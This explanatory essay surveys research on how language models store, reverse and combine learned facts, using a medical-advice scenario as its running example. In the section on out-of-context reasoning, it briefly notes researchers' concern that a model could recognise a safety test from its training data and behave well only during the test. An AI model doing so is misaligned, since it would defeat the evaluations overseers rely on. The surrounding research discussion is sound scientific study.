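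The trained model did much better than one that answered immediately, and better still with several attempts, but its accuracy on a single attempt remained low. It did much worse than a model with all the training texts in its prompt. The trained model did better on reversals it could work out from other facts it had learned.

In the medical case, the number of candidates matters a great deal. If only six chemicals treat the patient's condition, a model can go through them and recall the brand name of each. If the patient mentions a brand without saying what it is for, the model might have to search through thousands of chemicals. The model could therefore fail to recall a stored fact in one conversation that it can recall in another.

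Switching reasoning on also does not guarantee that a model reasons in the most useful way. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* tested four reasoning models on two sets of quiz questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step.

By default, the models did not reason in the way that best helped them recall facts, though this 2026 study also found that further training could improve this reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning let models recall single facts they could otherwise hardly ever produce, but that a model that invented facts while reasoning was more likely to answer wrongly.

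### Backward recall in people

People also find some things harder to recall backwards. Most of us recite the alphabet, or a poem learned by heart, much more slowly in reverse. Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people recalled sequences less well backwards than forwards. In one, Li and Lewandowsky (1995) found that changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall. Some psychologists infer that the two directions depend on different mechanisms.

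Berglund and colleagues nevertheless think the effect is milder in humans. People are slow to recite the alphabet backwards but can usually do it, whereas their fine-tuned models showed no sign of having learned the reverse direction. The researchers know of no human ordering effect that stark. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally also say who the first woman in space was.

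The comparison is loose because the psychological studies mostly concern memorised sequences, while the experiments on models concern facts about people. A closer test would teach volunteers invented facts in one order, then ask half of them the direct questions and the other half the reverse ones. Separate groups matter because answering one question reminds a person of the answer to the other.

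### How to run the test

For a particular fact and a particular model, the test has five steps:

1. Confirm that the model can recall the fact in the order in which it learned it.
2. Write a reverse question that has exactly one right answer and gives no hint of it.
3. Ask it as an open question in a new conversation, with reasoning switched off, and repeat it several times.
4. Do the same with reasoning switched on, allowing as much reasoning as the model had when it made the choice.
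5. Compare the results with what guessing would achieve and, if the model's probabilities are available, compare the right answer with wrong answers of the same type.

The tester has to ask the reverse question in a new conversation. If the same conversation already covers which brand contains the chemical, the fact is in the prompt, and the model only has to reverse it, which even the smallest GPT-3 model could do.

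Writing a fair reverse question takes more care than swapping two names. Calderon and colleagues give the example of the film *There's Still Tomorrow*, which premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" is a bad question because many films may have premiered there, so they added the director's name, Paola Cortellesi, to leave only one right answer. They discarded 31.5% of the facts when they checked whether the direct and reverse questions formed valid and non-trivial pairs.

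An added detail can also spoil the test, because a model might identify the film from the director's name without using the festival. A tester can check for this by leaving the festival out of the question. Similarly, a model asked for the famous child of Karen Lawrence might guess Jennifer Lawrence from the surname alone, so parents and children with different surnames make better test cases.

Testers should also check a wrong answer before counting it as a failure of recall. A model may decline to identify a private person, or, when asked to name any child of a celebrity's parent, it may correctly name the celebrity's sister. Testers should try more than one wording, because Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4's score seemed to depend on how the prompt was worded.

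The tester also has to decide how many correct answers count as success. One correct answer in ten shows that the model can sometimes recall the fact, which helps when testing whether the fact is stored. It does not show that the model could use the fact when it advised the patient, who received only one answer. The share of correct answers is better evidence of that, and the prompt should be as close as possible to the one the patient typed.

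## Testing whether separately learned facts are combined

A model can pass the tests of storage and recall and still give the patient bad advice. It may correctly state which chemical the brand contains and who should avoid that chemical, but fail to combine the two facts. Testing whether a model combines facts is harder than testing recall, because small changes to the test can change the result greatly. On questions that needed two facts, GPT-4o has scored as low as chance and as high as 84.5%.

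### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions about celebrities that each required two facts. The models often failed even when they could answer a separate question about each fact. Press and colleagues called the share of such failures the compositionality gap:

gap = (questions where the model knows both facts but gets the combined question wrong) ÷ (all questions where the model knows both facts)

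If a model knows both facts needed for 200 combined questions and gets 80 of them wrong, the gap is 80 ÷ 200 = 40%. The formula leaves out questions where the model lacks one of the facts, because a wrong answer there shows only that it didn't know something.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap in newer models. They showed each model ten worked examples and then a new item, such as a book title, for which it had to give the author's birth year. Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, which has 405 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model did just as well as the largest, so increasing the size beyond 70 billion didn't help. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, while o4-mini, a model of the same generation that can reason before it answers, had a gap of 18%.

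These averages cover very different tasks. Two of the four don't involve facts about the world. One is to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, and the other is to add 100 to a number and double the result. When Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a small Llama 3 model on a wider set of 18 tasks, its gap ranged from 20% to 100%.

### Ruling out shortcuts

A model can also answer a combined question correctly without combining the facts. Suppose it is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the 1984 Games. But a model could answer "United States" because many texts mention it along with Johansson, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

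The example comes from Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They built a test that counts a question only if it meets four conditions:

- The model answers the question about each single fact correctly.
- It answers the combined question without first writing down the bridge entity, which here is 1984.
- The starting item and the answer never appear in the same document. Most developers keep their training data secret, so Yang and colleagues searched 4.8 billion documents from public collections instead.
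- The model cannot guess the answer. If it still says "United States" when the question mentions only "the person" instead of Johansson, the question does not count.

Of roughly 100,000 candidate questions, 7,232 passed the search for shared documents and the other checks. When GPT-4o had learned both facts, it got 7.6% of the combined questions right if it answered immediately, but 92.8% with a chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 41 models, got 8.4% right when answering immediately.

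These low averages combine very different scores for different kinds of question. GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but only 5.7% when it was a year. The bridge is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions and a country in only 166, so the average mostly reflects performance on years. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because training texts more often present facts about a country together. A chemical is neither a country nor a year, so we can't assume that either score applies to the patient's medicine.

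Yang and colleagues also ran a similar test without the precautions, and the average score was about three times as high. They then found that for 85% of the celebrity questions Press and colleagues had used, the celebrity and the answer appeared together somewhere in a single public collection of training text. A high score on unfiltered questions is therefore weak evidence that a model combines facts, although this doesn't prove that the models took a shortcut on those questions. A filter this strict may also remove some questions that a model would have answered by combining facts.

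The best evidence that models sometimes combine real facts comes from OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published all its training text in order. Yang and colleagues found 110 questions that each combined two facts, where the model could recall both facts at some point in training and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. The starting item and the answer had never appeared together in the text it had been trained on.

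### Two invented facts

Researchers who invent the facts don't have to search billions of documents for shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 sets of two people and a city, such as Russ, Hay and the city of Showing. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. They put each fact in a separate question and answer, which they reworded 30 times.

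For 450 of the sets, they also trained the models on the combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", both with the answer alone and with a chain of thought. They held out the combined questions about the other 243 sets for the test.

On these questions, the models did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, although they recalled the single facts almost perfectly and generally did well with a chain of thought. To check whether the right answer had become even slightly more likely, Balesni and colleagues also compared the loss on the right city with the loss on a city picked at random from the other answers. For the two models where they could measure this, the losses were nearly the same throughout training. Intervening in a model's internal computation did not help either.

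If a clinic taught a model both facts about the medicine this way, the model might recite each one perfectly and still recommend the medicine whenever it had to answer immediately.

### Facts from the same document or prompt

In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues put the two facts in the same training document, with the sentence about Hay's birthplace right after the one about the marriage. Llama 3 8B could now answer some of the combined questions directly. It still could when the document also mentioned how tall Russ and Hay were and that they went climbing together. Its accuracy dropped when facts about three other couples came between the two sentences, and fell back to chance with ten. Even then, the loss was lower on the right answer than on random ones, so the model had learned something from the document.

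The model may not have been combining two facts in these cases. Balesni and colleagues point out that when "Showing" follows "Russ" in the same document, training can link the two names directly. The model could then answer without using Hay, much as it could link Scarlett Johansson to the United States.

They also tested Llama 3 8B without any fine-tuning by putting the facts in the prompt, mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples. The model again answered some of the questions correctly immediately. It couldn't have memorised a link between Russ and Showing beforehand, so it had to find both facts in the prompt and connect them.

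Real training texts probably vary a great deal in this respect. The leaflet for a well-known medicine gives its brand name, active chemical and warnings together. For a brand launched last year, one text may name the chemical while the warnings appear only in older texts that never mention the brand.

### One new fact and one old one

Balesni and colleagues came close to this last case in their final set of experiments. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts that each connected a fictional person to something real, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked questions whose answers the model might already have learned, such as who created Nadia's favourite language (Martin Odersky). They did this with 17 small sets of facts about different subjects.

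The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. When it answered immediately, it got about 20% of the questions that required combining the two right, well above chance. Nobody had written about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen and Martin Odersky together, so the model can't have memorised these answers.

The 20% includes questions where the model didn't know the older fact. If it had combined the facts perfectly, it would have scored about 0.99 × 0.65 = 64%. So it seems to have combined the facts in roughly 20 ÷ 64 = 31% of the cases where it knew both. This is a rough estimate, because it mixes 17 sets of facts and assumes that the model never got a combined question right without knowing both facts.

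Balesni and colleagues were surprised that the model could combine a new fact with an old one but not two new ones. Experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggest a possible reason. They trained a small model from scratch on facts in an artificial language and on questions that combined only some of those facts, then tested it on new combinations. The model learned to answer a new combination if its second fact had also come second in a combined question during training. Otherwise it stayed near chance however long it trained, even though it knew both facts. Whether the first fact had appeared in a combined question mattered much less.

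This fits the results with invented facts fairly well. Hay's birthplace was never the second step in any other chain, whereas Llama 3 had probably been trained on many sentences that required it to go from a description of a programming language to its creator. But Zhang and colleagues used a very small model and an artificial language, so their result may not hold for larger models trained on natural language. If it does, a model will connect a new brand name to an old warning more easily than an old brand name to a new warning.

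### What newer models can do

Newer models combine real facts much more often. On two-hop questions in a test published in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and GPT-4 scored 9.7%. The test links facts through numbers. For example, one question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts would mention Tesla and radon together, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. A model that always gave the most common answer to each type of question would score less than 5%.

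Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of three-hop questions right. One question asked for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. The model had to get from Pushkin to 37, from 37 to Nebraska and from Nebraska to the goldenrod, without writing down the intermediate steps. On four-hop questions, every model tested scored about the same as chance.

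These scores depend on adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers are called filler tokens because they contain no information about the answer. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions. Adding filler raised Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions from 17% to 31%. Filler probably helps because a model does some computation for every token it reads, so it can keep working on the question while it reads the numbers. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Two prompts with the same information can therefore differ in which facts the model combines.

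The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. The test therefore discouraged reasoning and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. If the model sometimes used hidden reasoning, its scores are too high. Its failure on four-hop questions is some evidence against this, since hidden reasoning should have helped there too.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared facts in a model's memory with facts in its prompt. They built questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" from Wikidata, a public database, and used a question only if the model knew every fact in the chain. With reasoning switched off, recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models got 37 to 64% of two-hop questions right from memory. On questions with four or more hops, none got more than 12% right.

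For the comparison, Detkov and colleagues wrote the facts into the prompt and gave every person and thing in them an invented name, so the models could not answer from memory. They also added 16 similar chains of facts as decoys. All three models now answered 100% of two-hop questions and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. Longer chains were still difficult, and even the best model, Kimi, fell from 99% at three hops to 29% at six.

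In a third version, the facts were in the prompt under their real names, so the models could use both the prompt and their memory. At six hops, they scored 36 to 71%, compared with 4 to 29% from the prompt alone and 2 to 6% from memory alone. Putting facts in the prompt can therefore help even when a model has already learned them. For example, a clinic's software could add a drug's chemical name to the prompt whenever a patient mentions its brand name.

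### When the facts are in the prompt

Models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. Detkov and colleagues also gave their models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points and asked them to name a point exactly two steps from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour correctly 99 to 100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time. This task is harder than following a chain of facts, because the model also has to check that the two points aren't directly connected.

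Smaller models have trouble with much easier questions. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), Allen-Zhu trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text, then gave them seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question about a birth year. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter models of the standard design beat that, at about 50%, and they lost most of their advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

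*Composition Collapse* (2026) reports a more extreme result for questions about dates and times. With the relevant facts in the prompt, models answered all the sub-questions correctly in only 21.8% of cases, and in those cases they still got the main question wrong 88.9% of the time. The 100% that Detkov and colleagues found therefore does not extend to every model and every pair of facts in a prompt.

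### Why the scores differ so much

The table shows how often models answered two-hop questions correctly at once in the main tests:

| Facts in the question | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts from separate texts | GPT-4o | Chance |
| One invented fact and one real one | Llama 3 8B | About 20% |
| Real facts, shortcuts filtered out | GPT-4o | 7.6% |
| The same, but only countries as the bridge | GPT-4o | 84.5% |
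| Four tasks with words, sums and real facts, no filter | GPT-4o | 51% |
| Real facts linked by numbers, with filler | Gemini 3 Pro | 60% |
| Real facts from Wikidata | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron | 37–64% |
| Wikidata facts in the prompt under invented names | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron | 100% |

Progress between models explains only part of the difference in scores. Four of the rows are for GPT-4o, and its scores range from chance to 84.5%, so much of the difference must come from the questions and from how the model learned the facts.

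The filters against shortcuts also differ. Yang and colleagues removed a question if the starting item and the answer appeared together in any document in their collection. Detkov and colleagues removed it only if Wikidata linked the two directly or if one name could be guessed from another. Many web pages probably mention both *Jaws* and the year of Steven Spielberg's birth, but Detkov and colleagues' filter would not remove a question connecting the two. Part of the 37 to 64% may therefore come from memorised answers.

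The percentages also differ in which questions they count. Yang and colleagues and Detkov and colleagues counted only questions where the model knew both facts. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and for Nadia's programming language cover all the questions, including any where the model lacked a fact. This matters a lot for Llama 3 8B, which didn't know a third of the older facts. It probably matters much less for Gemini 3 Pro, because the test used well-known facts. On the same test, Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right.

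Even among the facts it has learned, a model can do better with the most familiar ones, though not every model does. When the number-linked test was limited to the types of question with the most familiar facts, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly, from 60% to 53%.

None of these tests used medical facts, so their scores are weak evidence of whether a particular model would connect a brand of medicine with its danger. It would be more useful to take some other medicines, check that the model knows which chemical each one contains and what danger that chemical poses, and see how often it connects the brand with the danger.

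### Acting on a description

A two-hop question such as "Where was Russ's spouse born?" indicates which facts the model needs, in this case a marriage and a birthplace. A patient who asks for something to take for a headache mentions neither the chemical nor its dangers, so the model has to recall the relevant facts unprompted.

Some of the researchers who discovered the reversal curse had studied this kind of problem slightly earlier, in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023). *Taken out of context* introduced the term "out-of-context reasoning", borrowing "out-of-context" from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, and contrasted it with in-context learning, where the model takes the information from its prompt. The researchers were interested in it because a model might recognise a safety test from descriptions in its training data, and then behave well only for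 the test.

The researchers fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven imaginary chatbots, without any examples of what the chatbots would say. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and another said that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. They then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to "What's the weather like today?" The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German. To answer correctly, a model had to connect the company to the chatbot and the chatbot to the language, and then write in German.

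The models failed when the training set repeated each description in the same words. When it contained 300 paraphrases of each description, they succeeded fairly often if the prompt included the chatbot's name, and sometimes if it included only the company's. Larger models did better. Varied wording had also helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models answer questions about invented people, so repeating a warning in the same words may be a poor way to teach a model about a danger.

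### Conclusions that no text stated

Models can also learn facts that appear in none of their training texts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the position of a place called "City 50337", such as its distance from Sydney. The place was Paris, but the texts never identified it and left out every city within 2,000 kilometres of it. No single distance was enough to identify the city.

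The researchers did this with five cities, then asked the model directly which city each label stood for. It named the right city 56% of the time without reasoning beforehand. Picking at random among the five cities would have scored 20%. The model could also use what it had inferred. When asked to choose a typical food of the unknown city from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct food an average probability of 57%.

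Treutlein and colleagues found similar results with other hidden facts. In one experiment, the training texts showed only inputs and outputs of an unnamed mathematical function, for example that 19 gives 6. The model could often write down the rule, in this case to divide by three and round down. In another experiment, the training texts gave the results of individual coin flips. Models trained on a coin with an 80% chance of heads usually gave the answer "80%" a higher probability than models trained on a coin with a 70% chance did. Telling these two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined information from many separate texts.

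The results were unreliable. The model could not describe some of the more complicated functions, and its answers depended on the wording of the question. When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, it still did poorly, though better than guessing.

GPT-3.5 did worse at these tasks when the examples were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them, the opposite of what Detkov and colleagues found with chains of facts. With up to 200 examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, it essentially failed to identify the cities. The comparison isn't quite fair, because fine-tuning used about 5,000 examples for each city. But increasing the prompt from 10 examples to 200 hardly helped, so the number of examples is probably not the main reason for the difference. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the model probably worked out the city during fine-tuning, rather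 than recalling the distances and working it out when asked.

This matters when someone searches a model's training data to find out what the model learned. Suppose the data contained thousands of case reports in which patients with kidney disease became ill after taking a medicine, but no report said that the medicine was to blame. A search for a warning would find nothing, but the model might still have learned that the medicine is dangerous. Treutlein and colleagues similarly worried that if developers delete dangerous information from training data, a model may be able to reconstruct it from the remaining hints.

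### Inferring a cause from an observation

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether models can use facts from their training to explain what they observe, much as a doctor infers an illness from a symptom. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three imaginary chatbots, including Pangolin. They then showed the model a conversation in which its earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name.

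GPT-4o already said "Pangolin" 49% of the time before seeing any German replies, and it did so at least 84% of the time after seeing one or more. The replies clearly made a difference, even though the prompt didn't contain the description that connected them to the name.

It did not work for the other two chatbots. Albatross answers every question with a wrong yes or no, and Axolotl uses words that start with vowels. GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of such words. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three chatbots.

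Knowing the description of Axolotl did make GPT-4o easier to train. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned it in several rounds on replies with more and more words that start with vowels. After four rounds, half of the words in its replies started with vowels. A version that had never read the description needed seven rounds to reach half. So a fact that a model doesn't mention when asked can still affect how it behaves after further training.

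### Reading a failure

Failure to combine facts is only one of several reasons a model might answer a combined question wrongly. It might also fail to recall one of the facts. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts 80% of the time. If the lapses are independent, it will recall both only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so it can score at most 64% even if it combines them perfectly. If it scores 48%, it has combined the facts in 48 ÷ 64 = 75% of the cases where it could. Comparing its score with 100% instead of 64% would make it look much worse at combining facts than it is.

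The tester should also check that both single questions run in the same direction as the combined one, from the brand to the chemical and from the chemical to the danger. Otherwise, the reversal curse may explain the failure on the combined question.

If the model passes these checks and fails only when it has to answer immediately, the next step is to test it with a chain of thought. GPT-4o's score rose from 7.6% to 92.8% with a chain of thought, which shows that nearly all of those failures came from having to answer without reasoning first. To judge the advice the model gave the clinic's patient, we should test it under the conditions the clinic's software imposed. Failure on immediate answers tells us little about that advice if the software let the model reason first. If it didn't, success with a chain of thought shows only what the model could have done under other conditions.

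GPT-4o's results also show that a model's failure to combine invented facts can be weak evidence about whether it can combine real ones. GPT-4o did no better than chance with invented couples, but it could combine many real facts about countries.

### Reading a success

An immediate correct answer is good evidence that the model combined two facts if the answer is unlikely to appear in any text and the model can't guess it. To check for guessing, the tester can ask the question again without the brand name, because a model that warns every patient with kidney disease about every medicine will pass the original test without knowing anything about the medicine named in it.

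Even then, the model may have inferred the danger without first identifying the chemical. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for signs of the bridge entity inside a small Llama 3 model as it answered. They could detect the English opposite first when the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, but they found no sign of the director when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director. Their method can miss such signs, so this doesn't prove that the model skipped the step.

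A correct answer to a direct question also doesn't show that the model would have raised the danger unprompted. Asking "Is the chemical in this brand safe for people with kidney disease?" makes it almost obvious which facts to combine. The tester should also use requests in which a patient mentions the disease in passing and asks for something else, as patients often do.

Whether a success came from combining facts or from a shortcut matters more to researchers who study reasoning than to someone judging the recommendation. If the model had memorised a sentence saying that the brand is dangerous for people with kidney disease, it did not need to combine facts to give the warning. The only thing left to test is whether it could recall that sentence when the patient asked.

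## Finding out why the fact did not reach the answer

Suppose a model names the brand when given the chemical, but can't name the chemical when given the brand. It may have stored a single fact about the pair but be unable to retrieve it when given the brand. Or training may have taught it to get only from the chemical to the brand. In the first case, a better prompt might bring the fact out. In the second, the model lacks what it needs to answer the patient's question, even though its training data included a sentence that implies the answer. A failure to combine two facts has similar possible explanations, since the connection between them may be blocked or may never have formed.

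A model's answers alone rarely show which of these happened. Researchers have therefore studied how training changes the weights, what happens inside a model as it answers, and which changes to training eliminate the failures.

### What the training step rewards

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob". The model has to predict "Bob" from the words before it, and its loss on that word is

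loss = −log P(Bob | "Alice's husband is")

If the model gives "Bob" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, using natural logarithms. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.1. This calculation does not include the probability of "Alice" given "Bob's wife is". The model also had to predict "Alice" at the start of the sentence, but it did so before it had read "Bob". So training on the sentence does not directly reward a better answer to "Who is Bob's wife?"

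This explains why training doesn't directly help the reverse direction, but not why it doesn't help indirectly. Models often improve at things their training did not directly reward. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the probability of a whole sentence is the same whether it is calculated from left to right or from right to left. A model that had learned the probabilities of all sentences perfectly would therefore have the information needed for both directions.

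Zhu and colleagues (2024) analyzed a simplified one-layer model, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* recounts. Training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B, but not the one from B to A. If the weights start at zero, the probability of the correct forward answer approaches 1, while the probability of the correct reverse answer never rises above chance.

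### Two couples in a one-layer model

Ma and colleagues proved a similar result for another one-layer model, and a small example shows how it works. In their model, the score of each possible answer depends on the name in the question and on the relation, such as "husband" or "wife". Take two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dave, and train the model only on who the husbands are. In simplified form, the weights from each given name to each possible answer are:

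| Possible answer | Given Alice | Given Carol | Given Bob | Given Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dave | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When we ask for Alice's husband, Bob scores 1 and Dave scores 0. But when we ask for Bob's wife, Alice and Carol both have 0 in Bob's column, so the model can only guess. Ma and colleagues proved that this happens with any number of couples. The block of weights from husbands to wives stays at zero, so every wife gets the same score. When they trained such a model on ten pairs, its weights matched the prediction.

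They then added sentences that seem to say nothing, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call the Identity Bridge. In the one-layer model, these sentences are enough to break the reversal curse, although none of them says who Bob's wife is. We can see why from the weights for one couple:

| Possible answer | Given Alice | Given Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | x |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The husband sentence requires the 1 in the lower left, and the two identity sentences require the other 1s. No sentence determines x, the weight from Bob to Alice. But in this kind of model, training tends towards weights with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows of a table resemble each other. The norm of this table is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so training fills in the missing weight with a 1.

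The theorem relies on strong simplifications, such as the assumption that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. In a real model with 1 billion parameters, sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. Ma and colleagues had to use "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead, and repeat each fact about a husband six times, to get about half of the reverse questions right. The model also tended to learn a bad shortcut and answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy also depended on the names, ranging from nearly 100% when each name was a one-token number to about 10% when names were three tokens long.

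Evidence also comes from larger models trained on ordinary text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) estimates how much a particular training text affects a particular answer. When a prompt gave A and called for B, texts that mentioned A before B had far more influence than texts that mentioned B first, whose influence was close to zero. These are estimates, because retraining a large model without each text in turn would be impractical, but they fit the prediction from the one-layer models.

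### One person, two representations

The loss can't be the whole explanation, because some models learn to reverse facts under much the same loss. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained standard models on invented facts in which a single symbol stood for each person. The models saw many of the facts in both directions and the rest in only one. They then did well on the missing directions, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

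Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten people. Models trained in the usual way now got 0% of the reverse questions right.

Wang and Sun connect this with the binding problem, the question in neuroscience of how a brain joins separate pieces of information into one object. A language model recognises a name it reads in its lower layers and prepares a name it will produce in its upper layers. If these layers represent Alice differently, the model has no link between the two representations, and what it learns using one is of little use with the other.

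They suspect a second cause, which they call entanglement. When training changes what a model has stored about one person, it also changes what the model has stored about people with similar names. This side effect is larger when the internal activity for the two names overlaps more.

To test these ideas, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts an internal representation of the next person instead of the tokens of the name. This encourages the model to use the same representation in both roles. It learned to reverse facts, but did worse as they added layers or made more people share each name. One would expect this decline if entanglement were also a problem. The design only worked because they knew in advance where in the text each person's representation would form. They present their account as a conjecture.

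The binding account complements the loss-based one. Ordinary training doesn't directly reward the reverse direction, and whether that direction benefits indirectly seems to depend on how the model represents the people or things involved. Ma and colleagues' results with short and long names also fit this, because a one-token name is much closer to a single symbol than a three-token name is.

### Remedies for the reversal curse

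The most direct remedy is to train on reversed text. Golovneva and colleagues reversed the word order in their training texts but kept each name intact, so a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth began with Mary Lee Pfeiffer and ended with Cruise. In another version, they cut the text into random pieces of up to 25 tokens and reversed the order of the pieces. The models trained on both the original and the reversed texts.

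With the random pieces, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly named invented celebrities from their descriptions 99% of the time, up from 0%, although the original sentences had all put the name first. For celebrities whose original sentences had put the description first, its accuracy at giving the description from the name rose from 4% to 70%.

This works because the reversed text puts B before A, so the model is now trained to predict A from B. But the models learned something rather narrow. In a test with invented biographies, models trained on reversed text with intact names gave a person's full name from six details 99% of the time. When asked only for the surname, they were right 0.3% of the time. Models trained on text reversed word by word got the surname right 99.3% of the time and the full name 0% of the time.

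Golovneva and colleagues explain the first result by noting that a model may be unable to recall the later part of a name without first writing the earlier part. Whatever the reason, the training seems to have taught the models to produce a particular string of words from certain cues. If it had only given them access to a fact they already stored about each person, we would expect them to be able to give the surname too.

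Another remedy is to hide words in the training text and have the model fill them in. If the text is "Power is Knowledge", training may hide the first word, so the model has to predict "Power" from "Knowledge". Masked language models learn this way, using the text on both sides of each gap. Masked diffusion models do too, and they generate whole passages by filling in gaps step by step.

That is already practice in the reverse direction, but with the words in their original places. A reverse question would put the gap at the end, as in "Knowledge is ___". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains why practice with the first form can help with the second. In a one-layer model, the support that "Knowledge" gives to "Power" is the product of two numbers:

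support = attention × evidence

The evidence is a weight that stays the same wherever the words appear, while attention depends on their positions and determines how much of the evidence counts. Filling the gap in "___ is Knowledge" increases this weight, which the model can then use to fill the gap in "Knowledge is ___".

In experiments with one-layer models that saw pairs in only one order, masked diffusion models got 34 to 56% of the reverse questions right, while ordinary left-to-right models got none. Similarly, as LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, trained on facts about parents and children in one order, the right answers to the reverse questions became steadily more probable, though they remained less probable than the right answers to the forward questions.

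Coda-Forno and colleagues confirmed that models need to practice predicting A during training to answer the reverse question. They trained models to fill gaps but never hid A, so the models never had to predict it. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three sets of facts they tested this way. Masked models scored between 60 and 100% on the same facts when training sometimes hid A.

They also looked at what the successful models had learned. For 20 facts, they compared a model's internal state just before it produced B from A with its state just before it produced A from B, and found the two far apart. A consistent step might still have connected the two states, so they trained a probe to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. In a version of Gemma 3 trained with masked text, the probe could not distinguish this step from a step to an unrelated fact. In the masked model BERT, it mostly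 confused the reverse with other facts about the same thing. The probe could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link may exist.

These separate entries are compatible with the shared evidence in the diffusion models, because that evidence applies to two questions that both ask for "Power" given "Knowledge". To produce "Knowledge" from "Power", even the one-layer diffusion model needs a different weight. Both studies are therefore consistent with a model that has one entry for each direction, where training has to fill in both.

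So in the medical case, if an ordinary model only ever read the chemical before the brand, it probably never formed an entry leading from the brand to the chemical. No study of the weights has found a complete reverse entry that the model was failing to use. We still can't be certain, because the clearest results come from very small models and Coda-Forno and colleagues studied models whose reversal curse had already been removed.

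### The order of the layers

The evidence about why models fail to combine facts is more mixed. A model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. To answer "Where was Russ's spouse born?" immediately, it has to identify the spouse, Hay, in one layer and then use Hay to find the birthplace, the city of Showing, in a later one. Earlier research suggests that models store each fact mainly in a few neighbouring layers. If the marriage is stored in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace.

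This can't fully explain why the models scored no better than chance. If the facts were spread randomly over the layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and the models should have got roughly half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea anyway by forcing the order. They trained Llama 3 8B on the marriages while changing only the first dozen or so of its 32 layers, then on the birthplaces while changing only the next dozen. Finally, they trained all the layers on two-hop questions about some of the couples. They went through these stages twice, but the model still did no better than chance on questions about the other couples.

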